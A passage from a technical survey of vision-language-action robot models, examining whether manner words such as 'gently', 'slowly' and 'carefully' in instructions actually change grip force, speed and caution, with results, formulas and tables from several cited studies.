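An instruction stays the same for the whole task, but it may affect the movement only at certain moments. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for these moments by translating LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. Average success for π0.5 fell from 96.9 per cent in English to between 55 and 61 per cent in the other languages, and for OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1 to between 51 and 65 per cent. On the Goal group, both models scored between 6 and 17 per cent in every other language, roughly what they had scored with no instruction. In the groups where the scene reveals the task, they often succeeded even though they could not use the translated instruction. For example, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6 per cent on the Object group in French.

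To find the steps at which language mattered, Dong and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in the word vectors would change the action, and divided that by the same measure for the image:

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}} + \epsilon}$$

Here *t* is the step and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio was high at a minority of steps, which tended to be those where the model's internal activity under a foreign-language instruction differed most from its activity under the English one. In a sample of 100 failures, 53 first went wrong as the hand moved towards its target, 18 during the grasp and 10 during placement of the object.

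They also tried a repair that shifted the model's activity at the language-sensitive steps towards stored activity from similar moments in English runs. This raised π0.5 to about 80 to 82 per cent in all nine languages. Shifting it at every step worked almost as well, so most of the gain came from the English activity and little from choosing the right steps.

LIBERO's instructions mostly name objects and places, so it makes sense that they matter most while the robot is selecting where to move its hand. "Gently" would have to matter later, when the fingers close and the egg touches the bowl. In the tasks this study measured, language usually made the difference earlier, but the study cannot show whether a manner word would affect those later moments.

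### The right object and a failed grasp

Other experiments have found nearly the opposite failure. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several policies on 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting items. An intention counted as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any point. A version of π0 fine-tuned on the relevant robot data met this standard in 84.5 per cent of attempts, but it grasped the object in 54.4 per cent and completed the task in 30.4 per cent.

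A robot can fail a task without ignoring the instruction. Even when the object to pick up was the same, grasping success varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on where the robot was supposed to put it, although the grasp should have been the same.

However, the 84.5 per cent probably overstates how well the model understands language. The original scenes in this simulator contain only the object to move and its destination, so a policy can often head for the right object without using the instruction. When the instruction described the object indirectly and the scene also contained distractors, correct intentions fell to 38.9 per cent. In one such test, the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, a carrot, while a toy bunny was on the table. Attempts to move the wrong object rose sharply, though they had stayed near zero with only the indirect description or only the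 bunny.

### Are the training data to blame?

These results may reflect narrow training data rather than a limit of VLAs themselves. If each scene used for fine-tuning comes with only one task, a policy can learn to choose the task from the scene alone. LIBERO's Goal group supports this explanation. There the scene doesn't reveal the task, and the same models that ignore instructions elsewhere score about 97 per cent with instructions and 10 per cent without. But they may only have learned to tell ten English sentences apart, which would explain why their scores fall sharply when the instructions are translated.

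*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better support because it uses training scenes in which the image alone never shows which task to do. One type of scene has a target and five objects of other kinds, all within reach. The paper scores reaching the right object, which mostly reflects the choice, separately from lifting it, which mostly reflects handling. After training on 100 examples of each task, π0.5 reached the right object in 82 per cent of attempts and lifted it in 57 per cent. For kinds of object not included in this training, the figures were 81 and 54 per cent, so it had learned more than a list of labels. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 reached the right object in 76 per cent of attempts but lifted it in only 17 per cent.

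Zhao and colleagues then changed only the instruction in 100 fixed scenes. The hand reached the original target in 74 per cent of attempts under the original instruction and the new target in 72 per cent under the new one, so the instruction now determined where the hand went. But when the instruction was empty, the robot still reached some object every time and lifted one in 64 per cent of attempts, and it did much the same when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. Spatial phrases also remained a problem. Asked for the object to the left of another, for example, with two candidates of the same kind, the best model reached the correct one in 51 per cent of attempts, about the rate expected by chance.

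A few extra demonstrations can help on a physical robot too. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene. On a different task, putting the cup in a basket, it succeeded in none of ten attempts with no demonstrations of that task, two with one demonstration, and eight with two.

Hou and Zhao got weaker results at a larger scale. Training on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75 to 90 per cent, which they attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks and one original, success on the new ones rose from 0 to 28 per cent, but mixing in all 40 original tasks brought it back down to 4 per cent. Training π0.5 on 16 new tasks alone lowered its success on them from 26.2 to 6.2 per cent. They used a light form of fine-tuning and tested each task only five or ten times, so the figures are rough. Still, the objection needs qualifying, because adding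 varied instructions helps only if the common pairings of scene and task do not far outnumber them.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produces the missing variety artificially. Given a moment from an existing recording, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway, and translates it into a simple command like "turn left". A small policy trained on such commands then generates the movement, and the new instruction and movement join the training data. The same view now comes with several instructions and several actions, so *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is no longer close to zero. This raised success by 27 per cent in navigation with a wheeled robot and by a similar amount in picking up objects among distractors. The method depends on the small policy already having the behaviour, so producing examples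 of "gently" would first require a policy that could grip softly on command.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Their LangForce method trains two branches of one model, one of which chooses actions before it has access to the instruction. Besides the usual imitation of recorded movements, the model earns credit for

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}$$

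The fraction compares how likely the action is with the instruction and without it. By Bayes' rule, it is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. An action that would be the same under any instruction gets no credit. Average success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in SimplerEnv and from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent in RoboCasa. On a physical robot trained to pick up any of four vegetables in the same scene, it rose from 59.2 to 80.8 per cent. The vegetable test is the best evidence that the gain came from language, because in RoboCasa a model can succeed 44.6 per cent of the time without instructions, so reading them can help only a little.

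A third remedy needs no change to the original model. Fang and colleagues run it alongside a policy that sees only the images, and exaggerate the difference between the two:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the vision-only policy would move the hand 4 cm to the right, towards the egg, and the instruction "pick up the cup" reduces this to 2 cm. With *ω* = 1.5, the hand moves 1 cm to the right. With *ω* = 3, it moves 2 cm to the left, towards the cup. On LIBERO-CF, with *ω* = 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only policy, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3 per cent of attempts, up from 30.8 per cent, and its success rate rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. It still touched the old task's object in 52.2 per cent of attempts. In the tests on a physical robot, the success rate rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Too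 large an *ω* made the movements inaccurate.

This method can only strengthen an effect that the words already have. If "gently" doesn't change the policy's actions, there is no difference to strengthen. If the policy associates "gently" with approaching from the left, the method sends the hand further left.

Together, these gains show that much of the failure is reversible and that the models can use more language than they do after standard training. Better data may still not be enough for every kind of word, because all three remedies were tested mainly on instructions about where to go or which object to pick up, and the recordings contain many examples of both.

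### Where the instruction gets lost

An instruction swap tests whether changing the words changes the robot's movement. If the robot still picks up the egg when asked for the cup, the model may never have connected "cup" to the object on the table. It may also have made that connection without passing it to the part that generates movements, or passed it on only for a stronger habit to outweigh it. The robot picks up the egg in all three cases, so the swap alone can't distinguish them. Separate scores for reaching and lifting can distinguish choosing the wrong object from handling the right one badly, but they don't show where in the network the wrong choice arose. For this reason, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined target swaps with probes of the model's internal activity in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

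## Measuring force and speed when the robot is told to be gentle

A camera can't show whether a robot presses harder when told "firmly" instead of "gently". Two groups of researchers have therefore put touch sensors in a robot's fingertips, trained it on instructions that contain force words, and measured how hard it pressed in response to each word.

### Teaching a robot "softly" and "hard"

In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified π0 to take in a short history of touch-sensor readings, and its action expert to output a target force as well as a target position. People usually record robot demonstrations by remote control, which gives them no feel for the contact. Huang and colleagues used a handheld gripper instead, so the person demonstrating could feel how hard the plug was pushing back.

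In the main task, the robot pulls out a USB plug and inserts it into another socket. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations with soft handling and 100 with hard handling, and put "softly" or "hard" in the instructions. They recorded another 100 demonstrations of moving a charger to a power strip, with no force words in the instructions. The charger task therefore tests whether a word learned on one task changes the force the robot uses on another.

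The controller turns the target force into a movement. It compares the target with the force that the sensors measure and shifts the position target if the two differ by more than a threshold *τ*:

$$P_{\text{hybrid}} = P_{\text{target}} + \begin{cases} K\,(F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}}) & \text{if } \lVert F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}} \rVert > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

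Suppose *K* is 0.5 mm per newton, the target is 0.5 newtons and the sensors read 2.5 newtons. The controller then corrects the hand's position by 1 mm backwards, so the hand pushes less hard. The hand's position controls how hard it pushes on the socket, and the gripper's width separately controls how hard the fingers squeeze the plug. With this controller, the word "softly" can reduce the force directly by lowering *F*<sub>target</sub>.

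Huang and colleagues compared the forces with those of π0 and a variant called π0-fast. The table gives the average insertion force in newtons.

| Task and word | π0 | π0-fast | Tactile-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" (trained) | 2.41 | 2.61 | 0.51 |
| USB, "hard" (trained) | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| USB, "gently" | 2.35 | 2.79 | 0.75 |
| USB, "firmly" | 2.72 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| USB, "rigidly" | 2.53 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
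| USB, "harder" | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.94 |
| Charger, "softly" | 6.61 | 7.37 | 4.68 |
| Charger, "hard" | 5.69 | 6.42 | 9.13 |

The two π0 models pushed with about the same force whatever word they were given, though on the charger both pushed harder for "softly" than for "hard". Tactile-VLA used five times as much force for "hard" as for "softly" on the USB plug, and about twice as much on the charger.

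The paper does not give the number of trials behind these forces or how much they varied, though for grasping it reports success over ten trials per object and forces averaged over five. If the words have no effect on the π0 models, the spread of those models' average forces gives a rough estimate of how much averages in this experiment vary by chance. Across the six USB words, that spread is 0.43 newtons for π0 and 0.53 for π0-fast. Tactile-VLA's gap of 2.06 newtons between the trained words is far larger, and so is its gap of 4.45 on the charger, where the π0 models' averages differ by a little under 1 newton. But chance could easily explain why Tactile-VLA's average for "harder", 2.94 newtons, is 0.37 newtons above its average for "hard". Huang and colleagues present the "harder" result as evidence that the model can go beyond its training.

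The low success rate on the USB task is another reason for caution. Tactile-VLA completed it in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for the charger, and the paper doesn't state whether the force averages include failed insertions. A plug that misses the socket may meet quite different resistance from one that goes in.

The charger result is still the most interesting one in the table. "Softly" produced 0.51 newtons on one task and 4.68 on the other, so the model had not just stored one force for each word. Some of the difference may come from the sockets, since a stiffer socket pushes back harder. But the forces for the two words fall on either side of the 5.7 to 7.4 newtons that the π0 models applied, which is what we would expect if each word shifts the force the model would otherwise use for the task.

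### When the object already sets the force

Tactile-VLA also adjusted its grip when the instruction contained no force word. After 50 demonstrations with each of six objects, it lifted six new ones with forces that suited them. It picked up a blueberry without visible damage in all ten attempts, while π0 never did. This complicates the measurement, because if a robot holds an egg softly when asked to hold it gently, the egg alone may be the reason. The soft grip can be attributed to the adverb only if the robot grips the same egg harder when asked to hold it firmly.

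A third model shows how easily training can mix up the effect of a word with the effect of an object's appearance. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected over 10,000 recordings for *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*. They had a language model add phrases such as "gently secure" to the instructions, based on properties such as the object's fragility and stiffness. A policy can therefore learn the right force from how an object such as chocolate looks, without using the word. The finished model succeeded in 64.8 per cent of attempts across seven tasks, compared with 37.1 per cent for π0.5 without touch. The researchers don't report how much force the robot used when the words were swapped, so this improvement could come entirely from the touch sensors.

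A version of Tactile-VLA that generates written reasoning was trained to wipe a whiteboard and then tested on a blackboard, where its first attempt, at the default force of 3.5 newtons, left the chalk behind. It then generated text saying more force was needed, and pressed with 6.7 newtons on the next attempt. This version succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the version without reasoning. The text may have caused the increase in force, but so may the touch readings from the failed attempt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

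### Gentle and firm versions of the same movement

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, ran a larger comparison in simulation. They replayed existing LIBERO recordings with a simulated touch-sensing gripper and made gentle and firm versions of the same movement by changing the stiffness of the gripper's control. Once the fingers have closed on an object and stopped moving, the grip force is roughly

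$$F \approx K_p\,\delta$$

where *K<sub>p</sub>* is the stiffness and *δ* is how far inside the object's surface the target position of the fingers lies. With a *δ* of 15 mm, for example, the firm setting of 2,000 newtons per metre gives 30 newtons and the gentlest setting, 200, gives 3. The researchers added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the firm versions and "gently" or "softly" to those for the gentle ones. They trained on nine tasks, each of which consists of putting a grocery item such as a tin of soup in a basket.

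Two of the training sets recorded the width of the gripper as a continuous number, together with the forces on the fingertips. The third recorded only whether the gripper was open or closed. Each cell in the next table shows the result for firm words, then for gentle ones. The peak is the average of the highest 5 per cent of readings.

| Training set | Success | Average grip (N) | Peak grip (N) |
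|---|---|---|---|
| Force targets, gentle at 25% of firm stiffness | 87% / 79% | 31.3 / 8.5 | 61.3 / 19.9 |
| Force targets, gentle at 10% | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 | 62.7 / 11.4 |
| Open or closed only, gentle at 10% | 86% / 87% | 35.8 / 34.6 | 65.7 / 65.0 |

The open-or-closed policy squeezed almost equally hard for both kinds of word. It also had the best success rate for gentle instructions, because a tin held with 34.6 newtons rarely slips. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank this policy first on gentle instructions without measuring how hard it squeezed.

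However, the experiment made this failure unavoidable. The gentle and firm recordings differed in the stiffness of the gripper, which the commands "open" and "closed" don't specify. In the tests, the gripper ran at the firm stiffness throughout. The failure is therefore not evidence about how well the model understands English.

With force targets, the gentle words cut the average grip force by 89 per cent in the harder version and by 73 per cent in the easier one. The easier version is probably better evidence that the robot followed the instruction, since it still finished 79 per cent of the gentle tasks. In the harder version it failed almost half of them, and the paper doesn't separate the forces in successful attempts from those in failed ones. Some of the failures come from the lower stiffness itself. When the researchers replayed recordings from this group of LIBERO tasks, with no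 model involved, 84 per cent succeeded at full stiffness and 73 per cent at a tenth of it.

### Does the robot need to feel, or only to learn the numbers?

Tactile-VLA differs from π0 in its touch readings, its force targets and its controller, so comparing the two can't show which of these makes "softly" work. Wu and colleagues tested touch readings and force targets separately, using the training set with gentle grips at 10 per cent. What they call force supervision means that errors in the predicted fingertip forces count towards the training error:

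$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\, e_d^2$$

Here *e<sub>d</sub>* is the error in the *d*-th of *D* output numbers. The weight *w<sub>d</sub>* is 1 for position and gripper width. For forces, it is 0.1 with force supervision and 0 without.

| What the policy had | Success, firm / gentle | Average grip, firm / gentle (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither touch input nor force supervision | 0% / 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
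| Touch input only (three kinds) | 37–40% / 1% | 2.5–3.0 / 1.1–2.0 |
| Force supervision only | 82% / 45% | 30.4 / 3.1 |
| Both (four combinations) | 82–87% / 31–52% | 28.5–32.4 / 3.3–3.7 |

Force supervision accounts for nearly all of the policy's ability to adjust its grip to the instruction. Even without a sense of touch, a policy gripped ten times as hard when told "firmly" as when told "gently". Adding touch raised the success rate on gentle instructions by at most 7 percentage points, and in one combination lowered it by 14.

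In May 2026 the researchers took the failure of the policy with neither ingredient as confirmation that gentle grasping requires awareness of contact forces. Their November follow-up, *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead credited the main gains to learning force targets and having a controller that can carry them out. It also points out that the policy with force supervision alone still depends on touch at a lower level, because the controller uses the fingertip sensors to reach the force the policy sets. So the robot needs touch to produce a force of 3 newtons, but not to learn that "gently" calls for about that much.

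A robot can succeed without touch or force supervision. The open-or-closed policy had neither and succeeded 86 per cent of the time under firm words, though it learned from different data and produced a different kind of command. The policy in the first row probably scored zeros because its controller followed force targets that the policy had never learned to set.

This is an awkward case for Harnad's theory of grounding, which requires the word "gently" to be connected to a detector for force. The policy with force supervision alone receives no force readings as input. It learned to output a low number after certain words, which a hand-written rule could also do. Whether it learned more than such a rule depends on how it responds to words that were not in its training.

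### Words that were not in the training data

Both groups tried this. One way to compare their results is to ask how much of the force difference between trained words survives between untrained ones:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{firm, untrained}} - F_{\text{gentle, untrained}}}{F_{\text{firm, trained}} - F_{\text{gentle, trained}}}$$

In Tactile-VLA's USB task, the untrained words were "firmly" and "gently", and *r* = (1.98 − 0.75) / (2.57 − 0.51), or about three fifths. In Tabero, the policy that read touch from the movement of markers on the sensor's surface applied 18.1 newtons for "forcefully" and 14.5 for "lightly", both untrained words, so *r* = (18.1 − 14.5) / (32.4 − 3.7), or about an eighth. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of touch input, and *r* was even smaller.

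| Policy | Gap between trained words (N) | Gap between untrained words (N) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactile-VLA, USB | 2.06 | 1.23 | 60% |
| Tabero, marker movement | 28.7 | 3.6 | 13% |
| Tabero, force readings | 25.2 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Tabero, touch images | 27.0 | 1.2 | 4% |

These shares depend a lot on the choice of words. With "rigidly" in place of "firmly", the figure for Tactile-VLA rises to 81 per cent. The tasks and training methods also differ, so the table doesn't prove that Tactile-VLA has the better grasp of English. But "lightly" means nearly the same as "gently", and the Tabero robot's peak grip was 40.8 newtons under "lightly", compared with 11.4 under the gentle words it was trained on.

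Huang and colleagues interpret the Tactile-VLA results as transfer of meaning. In their view, the vision-language model has already learned from text that "gently" resembles "softly", so training on two words connects all the related words to force. A few demonstrations would then be enough to ground many words.

The models may instead be interpolating. If so, training ties one region of the model's internal activity to a low force and another to a high one, and any word that falls between them produces an intermediate force, whatever the word means. In Tabero, the midpoint between the two trained forces is 18.05 newtons, and "forcefully" produced 18.1 with one kind of touch input. A policy that ignored the word's meaning and applied the midpoint would have produced almost the same force. With the other two kinds of touch input, "forcefully" produced less than the midpoint.

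The two explanations overlap because a word's position relative to other words in a language model reflects how people use it, which is part of its meaning. Tactile-VLA's forces for "gently", "firmly" and "rigidly" are in a sensible order, and the force for "gently" is much closer to the force for "softly" than to the force for "hard". This is hard to explain unless the model's prior knowledge of the words contributed. The only such evidence from the three Tabero policies is that they all gripped harder for "forcefully" than for "lightly", which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

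Neither set of force measurements includes the controls that would help settle this, such as an instruction without an adverb or one with an irrelevant word like "today". If "put the soup in the basket today" also gave about 15 newtons, the result for "lightly" would be the robot's response to any unfamiliar wording.

### From the simulator to a physical gripper

Simulated contact is cleaner than real contact, so the follow-up, *Tacinf*, tested whether the effect also occurs on a physical arm. Wu and colleagues trained policies only on simulated data and ran them on a robot that picked up a carton of Vitasoy (a soy drink), a Coca-Cola and a cookie. Each policy had 20 attempts per object and force level. The table gives the measured grip force in newtons under firm and then gentle instructions, for the four policies with the highest success rates.

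| Touch input | Vitasoy | Coca-Cola | Cookie | Mean, real robot | Mean, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force readings, fed to the action expert | 19.7 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 | 6.9 / 6.3 | 11.5 / 8.6 | 19.2 / 7.0 |
| Force readings, fed to the vision-language part | 10.8 / 5.7 | 10.0 / 8.3 | 7.6 / 3.1 | 9.5 / 5.7 | 19.8 / 7.7 |
| Marker movement | 20.1 / 10.3 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 18.6 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 9.4 | 20.2 / 7.7 |
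| Touch images | 13.1 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 7.0 | 18.9 / 10.6 | 14.1 / 9.4 | 19.9 / 8.1 |

In all twelve pairs the grip is firmer under the firm instruction, which would be very unlikely if the words had no effect. But the average difference in grip force between the two instructions falls from about 12 newtons in simulation to 4.4 on the robot. For the first policy gripping the cookie, it falls from 17 newtons to 0.6. The robot's success rates barely reflect this drop, since that policy still picked up the cookie in at least 90 per cent of attempts under both instructions.

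A gap of 0.6 newtons may not be real. The forces are estimates from the sensor manufacturer's software, and the researchers found the readings from individual fingertips inaccurate. They therefore add the readings from the two fingers and rely on the totals only for relative trends. The gaps of 8 to 10 newtons are still decent evidence that the words changed the grip, but the two smallest gaps are not.

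Some of the effect may be lost after the policy has responded to the word. The forces on the real gripper differ from those the policies commanded, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the settings of the gripper's controller. In separate tests, they kept the same policy but turned off the controller's force feedback. The robot's score fell to zero for wiping a blackboard and from 7 to 3 out of 10 for swiping a card.

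### "Quickly" and "slowly"

A robot can obey "slowly" without force targets. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on the 40 LIBERO tasks with "quickly" or "slowly" in the instruction, and the model finished the task at the requested relative speed in 52.6 per cent of attempts. The model completes nearly all of these tasks, so if the test only checks whether the robot moved faster or slower than normal, as instructed, a robot that ignored the word would score about the same.

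They then added a module that recognises the tempo word from the model's internal activity and multiplies each shift of the hand by 1.3 or 0.7. The score rose to 89.7 per cent without any change to π0.5. The model's internal activity evidently differed between the two words, and the arm could move at both speeds, but training had not linked the words to the speeds. Researchers have also changed a robot's speed through activation steering, and π0.7 accepts a label for the length of an episode, but neither method uses the adverb to set the speed.

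### "Carefully"

There is very little evidence on whether "carefully" or "cautiously" changes how a robot moves. Researchers have measured some of what a careful robot would do, such as avoiding collisions, but mostly with instructions that didn't ask for care. No one seems to have published a test that adds "carefully" to a robot arm's instruction and measures how far the arm stays from nearby objects, such as a glass, or whether the robot looks again before letting go of what it is holding.

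*VLSA* (2025) reports that π0.5 avoided collisions in fewer than a fifth of its attempts on a safety version of LIBERO, although it completed more than half of the tasks. Many of its successes must therefore have included a collision. A safety layer raised collision avoidance to between 69 and 78 per cent by making the smallest change to each action needed to keep the arm within set limits. This is a kind of careful behaviour, but it comes from the layer's constraints and does not require a word such as "gently" in the instruction.

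*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) reports a similar result for six systems that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of their successful runs included contact with an obstacle. The shape of the surroundings and the system's recent movements predicted imminent collisions better than signals from the policy itself did, and there was rarely a safe action close to the one the policy preferred. If that holds for other robots, the word "carefully" would have to change the plan, because a slightly more cautious version of the same movement would not be enough.

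Research on driving models comes closer to a real test. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) adds hazards such as a crossing pedestrian to recorded scenes and examines the path that the model plans. Compared with letting the model write its own reasoning, an instruction to stop immediately raised the share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5, which still collided in more than half of the cases. For Alpamayo 2, none of the instructions changed the share by more than 2.6 points. The instruction may have less effect on the newer model, or the model may already brake in most of the cases where braking helps. "Stop" is also a much blunter word than "carefully", so a model that barely responds to "stop" is unlikely to respond much to "carefully".

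*Drive My Way* (2026) comes closest to testing the word "carefully". It gives a driving VLA conservative or aggressive instructions and measures its speed, acceleration and distance from the car ahead. Under conservative instructions, the car accelerated less and changed lanes less often. When something blocked the road, it slowed down and waited for the opposite lane to clear, while under aggressive instructions it overtook at once. The paper attributes the difference in safety margins largely to a time-to-collision threshold, which the developers made stricter for conservative instructions and looser for aggressive ones. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds.

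## Building the link from a manner word to a control setting

Lee and colleagues' module responds to "slowly" by multiplying a robot's movements by 0.7, a number its developers chose. Other researchers similarly decide in advance which physical quantities an instruction can change, then write or train a translator that turns the words into values for those quantities. With this approach, the robot's policy doesn't need to have learned what the words mean, but the translator can still pick a bad value, and it can't convey any aspect of the instruction that those quantities don't cover.

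### Adverbs as corrections

An early version treats an adverb as a correction to the robot's last attempt. Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, start with a skill that has a few adjustable parameters, such as a throw with a target height and an arrival time. A person watches the throw and says something like "a little faster", and the robot updates the parameters:

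$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \Lambda(l, \tau_t)$$

Here *τ<sub>t</sub>* stands for the parameters of the latest attempt, *l* for the phrase, and *Λ* for a learned function that outputs the change. The function takes *τ<sub>t</sub>* as well as *l* because "a little faster" may require a bigger change for a slow throw than for a quick one. To train it, the researchers ran the skill with two random sets of parameters, attached a phrase describing how the second run differed from the first, and recorded the difference between the parameters.

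They needed only 30 such examples for a simulated ball throw and 50 for a simulated arm that slides a puck. A program labelled the throwing examples, and crowd workers labelled the puck examples. With adverbs, the robot needed an average of 2.1 attempts to get close enough to the target in the throwing task and 3.6 in the puck task. A standard method that learns from a numerical score after each attempt needed 34.1 and 16.3. The comparison favours adverbs because "slower" gives the direction of the error and a score does not, but that is also a good reason to use words.

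The designers themselves chose two scales for each task and encoded each phrase as a position on them. For example, "a little higher and much more to the left" became [1, −3] before rescaling. Only "faster" and "slower" were manner words. Spiegel and Konidaris mention "crack the egg gently" as a command that robots should be able to use, but neither of their skills has a force parameter that "gently" could map to.

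### A language model that writes the goal

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 in place of hand-encoded phrases. GPT-4 first expands the user's request into a description of the movement, following a template. It then writes code that sets the weights and targets in a reward function:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

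Each *r<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the robot in state *s*, taking action *a*, is from a target *ψ<sub>i</sub>*. The function *n<sub>i</sub>* turns that gap into a penalty, and *w<sub>i</sub>* sets how much the penalty counts. For body height, *r* is the current height minus the target height, so GPT-4 can make a robot dog crouch by lowering the target. Planning software then searches for the movements with the highest total reward and repeats the search at every control step.

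This approach reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks with a simulated robot dog and a simulated robot hand, including walking on two legs and opening a tap. A version in which the language model could only call ready-made movements handled 50 per cent. The language model only had to describe what the result should look like, not which motors to turn, and text contains far more about results than about motors.

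However, the researchers supplied the list of reward terms. GPT-4 could combine and reweight them, but if the list had no term for contact force, it could only approximate "gently" by adjusting something related, such as speed.

### Estimating how hard to grip

DeliGrasp works directly on grip force. Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, asked GPT-4 to estimate an object's mass *m*, its friction coefficient *μ* against the fingers, and its springiness. The smallest force that keeps the object from slipping is then

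$$F_{\min} = \frac{m g}{\mu}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The gripper closes in small steps until the contact force reaches this value. For "empty paper cup", GPT-4 estimated 10 grams and a friction coefficient of 0.4, which gives 0.25 newtons. For "paper cup filled with water" it estimated 250 grams and 0.6, which gives 4.1 newtons. The change in wording made the robot grip about 16 times as hard.

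Xie and colleagues tested DeliGrasp on 12 objects, including a raspberry, a paper aeroplane and a hard taco, with ten attempts each. It lifted them without damage in 80 per cent of attempts. The best conventional method, which tightens its grip when it senses slipping, succeeded in 55 per cent, and closing the gripper with full force succeeded in 28 per cent. When GPT-4 chose the grip settings directly, without first estimating the object's properties, the figure was 70 per cent. The gap between 96 and 84 successes out of 120 may be partly luck, but it may also reflect less accurate force estimates. On average, GPT-4 overestimated the necessary force by a factor of 1.95 with the formula and 2.55 without it. Xie and colleagues point out that a language model can estimate mass better than grip force because mass is a common quantity.

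The verb was "pick" in all of these tests. In a separate demonstration, changing it to "check", as in checking an avocado for ripeness, reduced the force from 3.92 to 0.5 newtons. "Check" is close to a manner word here, since the robot grasps the same object in both cases and only the way it holds the object differs. The change in verb worked because the prompt allowed the language model to depart from the formula for some verbs.

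A word in the instructions can still fail to change the estimated mass. In another test, the instructions described unusual objects, and the success rate depended heavily on whether the estimated mass reflected the description. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo, using the original prompt, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on comparisons between objects and prompted to compare masses before answering.

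| Object and real mass | GPT-4 Turbo: estimate, success | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo: estimate, success |
|---|---|---|
| Larger avocado, 307 g | 200 g, 20% | 300 g, 100% |
| Wet sponge, 92 g | 20 g, 0% | 75 g, 90% |
| Crocheted flower, 26.5 g | 10 g, 0% | 29 g, 100% |
| Old-growth timber, 925 g | 450 g, 0% | 1,000 g, 100% |

GPT-4 Turbo presumably contained the information that large avocados are heavier than ordinary ones, but it gave a large avocado's weight as 200 grams, the same figure GPT-4 had given for an ordinary one. Even with an explicit translator from words to control settings, a model may not apply what it has learned about a word.

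### Setting the stiffness of the arm

A translator can also work alongside a VLA. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, let a VLA choose where the hand should go, about three times a second, while a separate vision-language model chooses how stiffly the arm should hold to that path, about once a second. A stiff arm pushes hard against anything in its way, and a compliant one gives. The vision-language model receives camera images, the task description and force readings. It first classifies the moment as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and then outputs a stiffness for each direction. A controller running 1,000 times a second adjusts the result:

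$$K_{\text{final}} = K_{\text{VLM}} \cdot \alpha, \qquad 0.2 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The factor *α* falls when the measured force exceeds a safe threshold. Suppose the model picks a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the VLA's target lies 1 cm below the table. The hand would press with about 10 newtons, or with 2 newtons when *α* is at its minimum.

Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer excessive forces than with the VLAs alone, in simulation and on a physical robot. The remaining failures were mostly slips and small misalignments. But the designers wrote a rule into the prompt that the vision-language model should use the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, and much of the gentleness comes from that rule. The simplified prompt in the paper has no rule for adverbs. "Gently" could influence the model through the task description, but Zhang and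 colleagues don't compare instructions with and without it. The stiffness setting also applies only to the arm, so the robot could still crush an egg with its fingers while lowering it softly into a bowl.

### Whose "gently"?

All these systems need a number, and people may not agree on one. Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, asked ten people to translate between words and forces. Each person received 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right", and moved a robot arm to match each one. The person then held the arm while it moved with random forces of 0.5 to 15 newtons, and described each movement using a vocabulary of 18 direction words and 12 modifiers, including "softly", "lightly" and "harshly".

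The researchers write that a phrase like "gently left" could correspond to "remarkably different force profiles across users". They don't put a figure on the disagreement, and "gently" was not one of the 12 modifiers. They did consider the differences large enough to remove before training a model, by rescaling the forces:

$$F' = \frac{F - F_{\text{lowest}}}{F_{\text{highest}} - F_{\text{lowest}}}$$

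Suppose one person's forces range from 1 to 5 newtons and another's from 4 to 20. If the first person uses 2 newtons for "softly" and the second uses 8, both become 0.25 when each person's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model can learn from the rescaled data that "softly" lies towards the bottom of a person's range, but not how many newtons a robot should apply.

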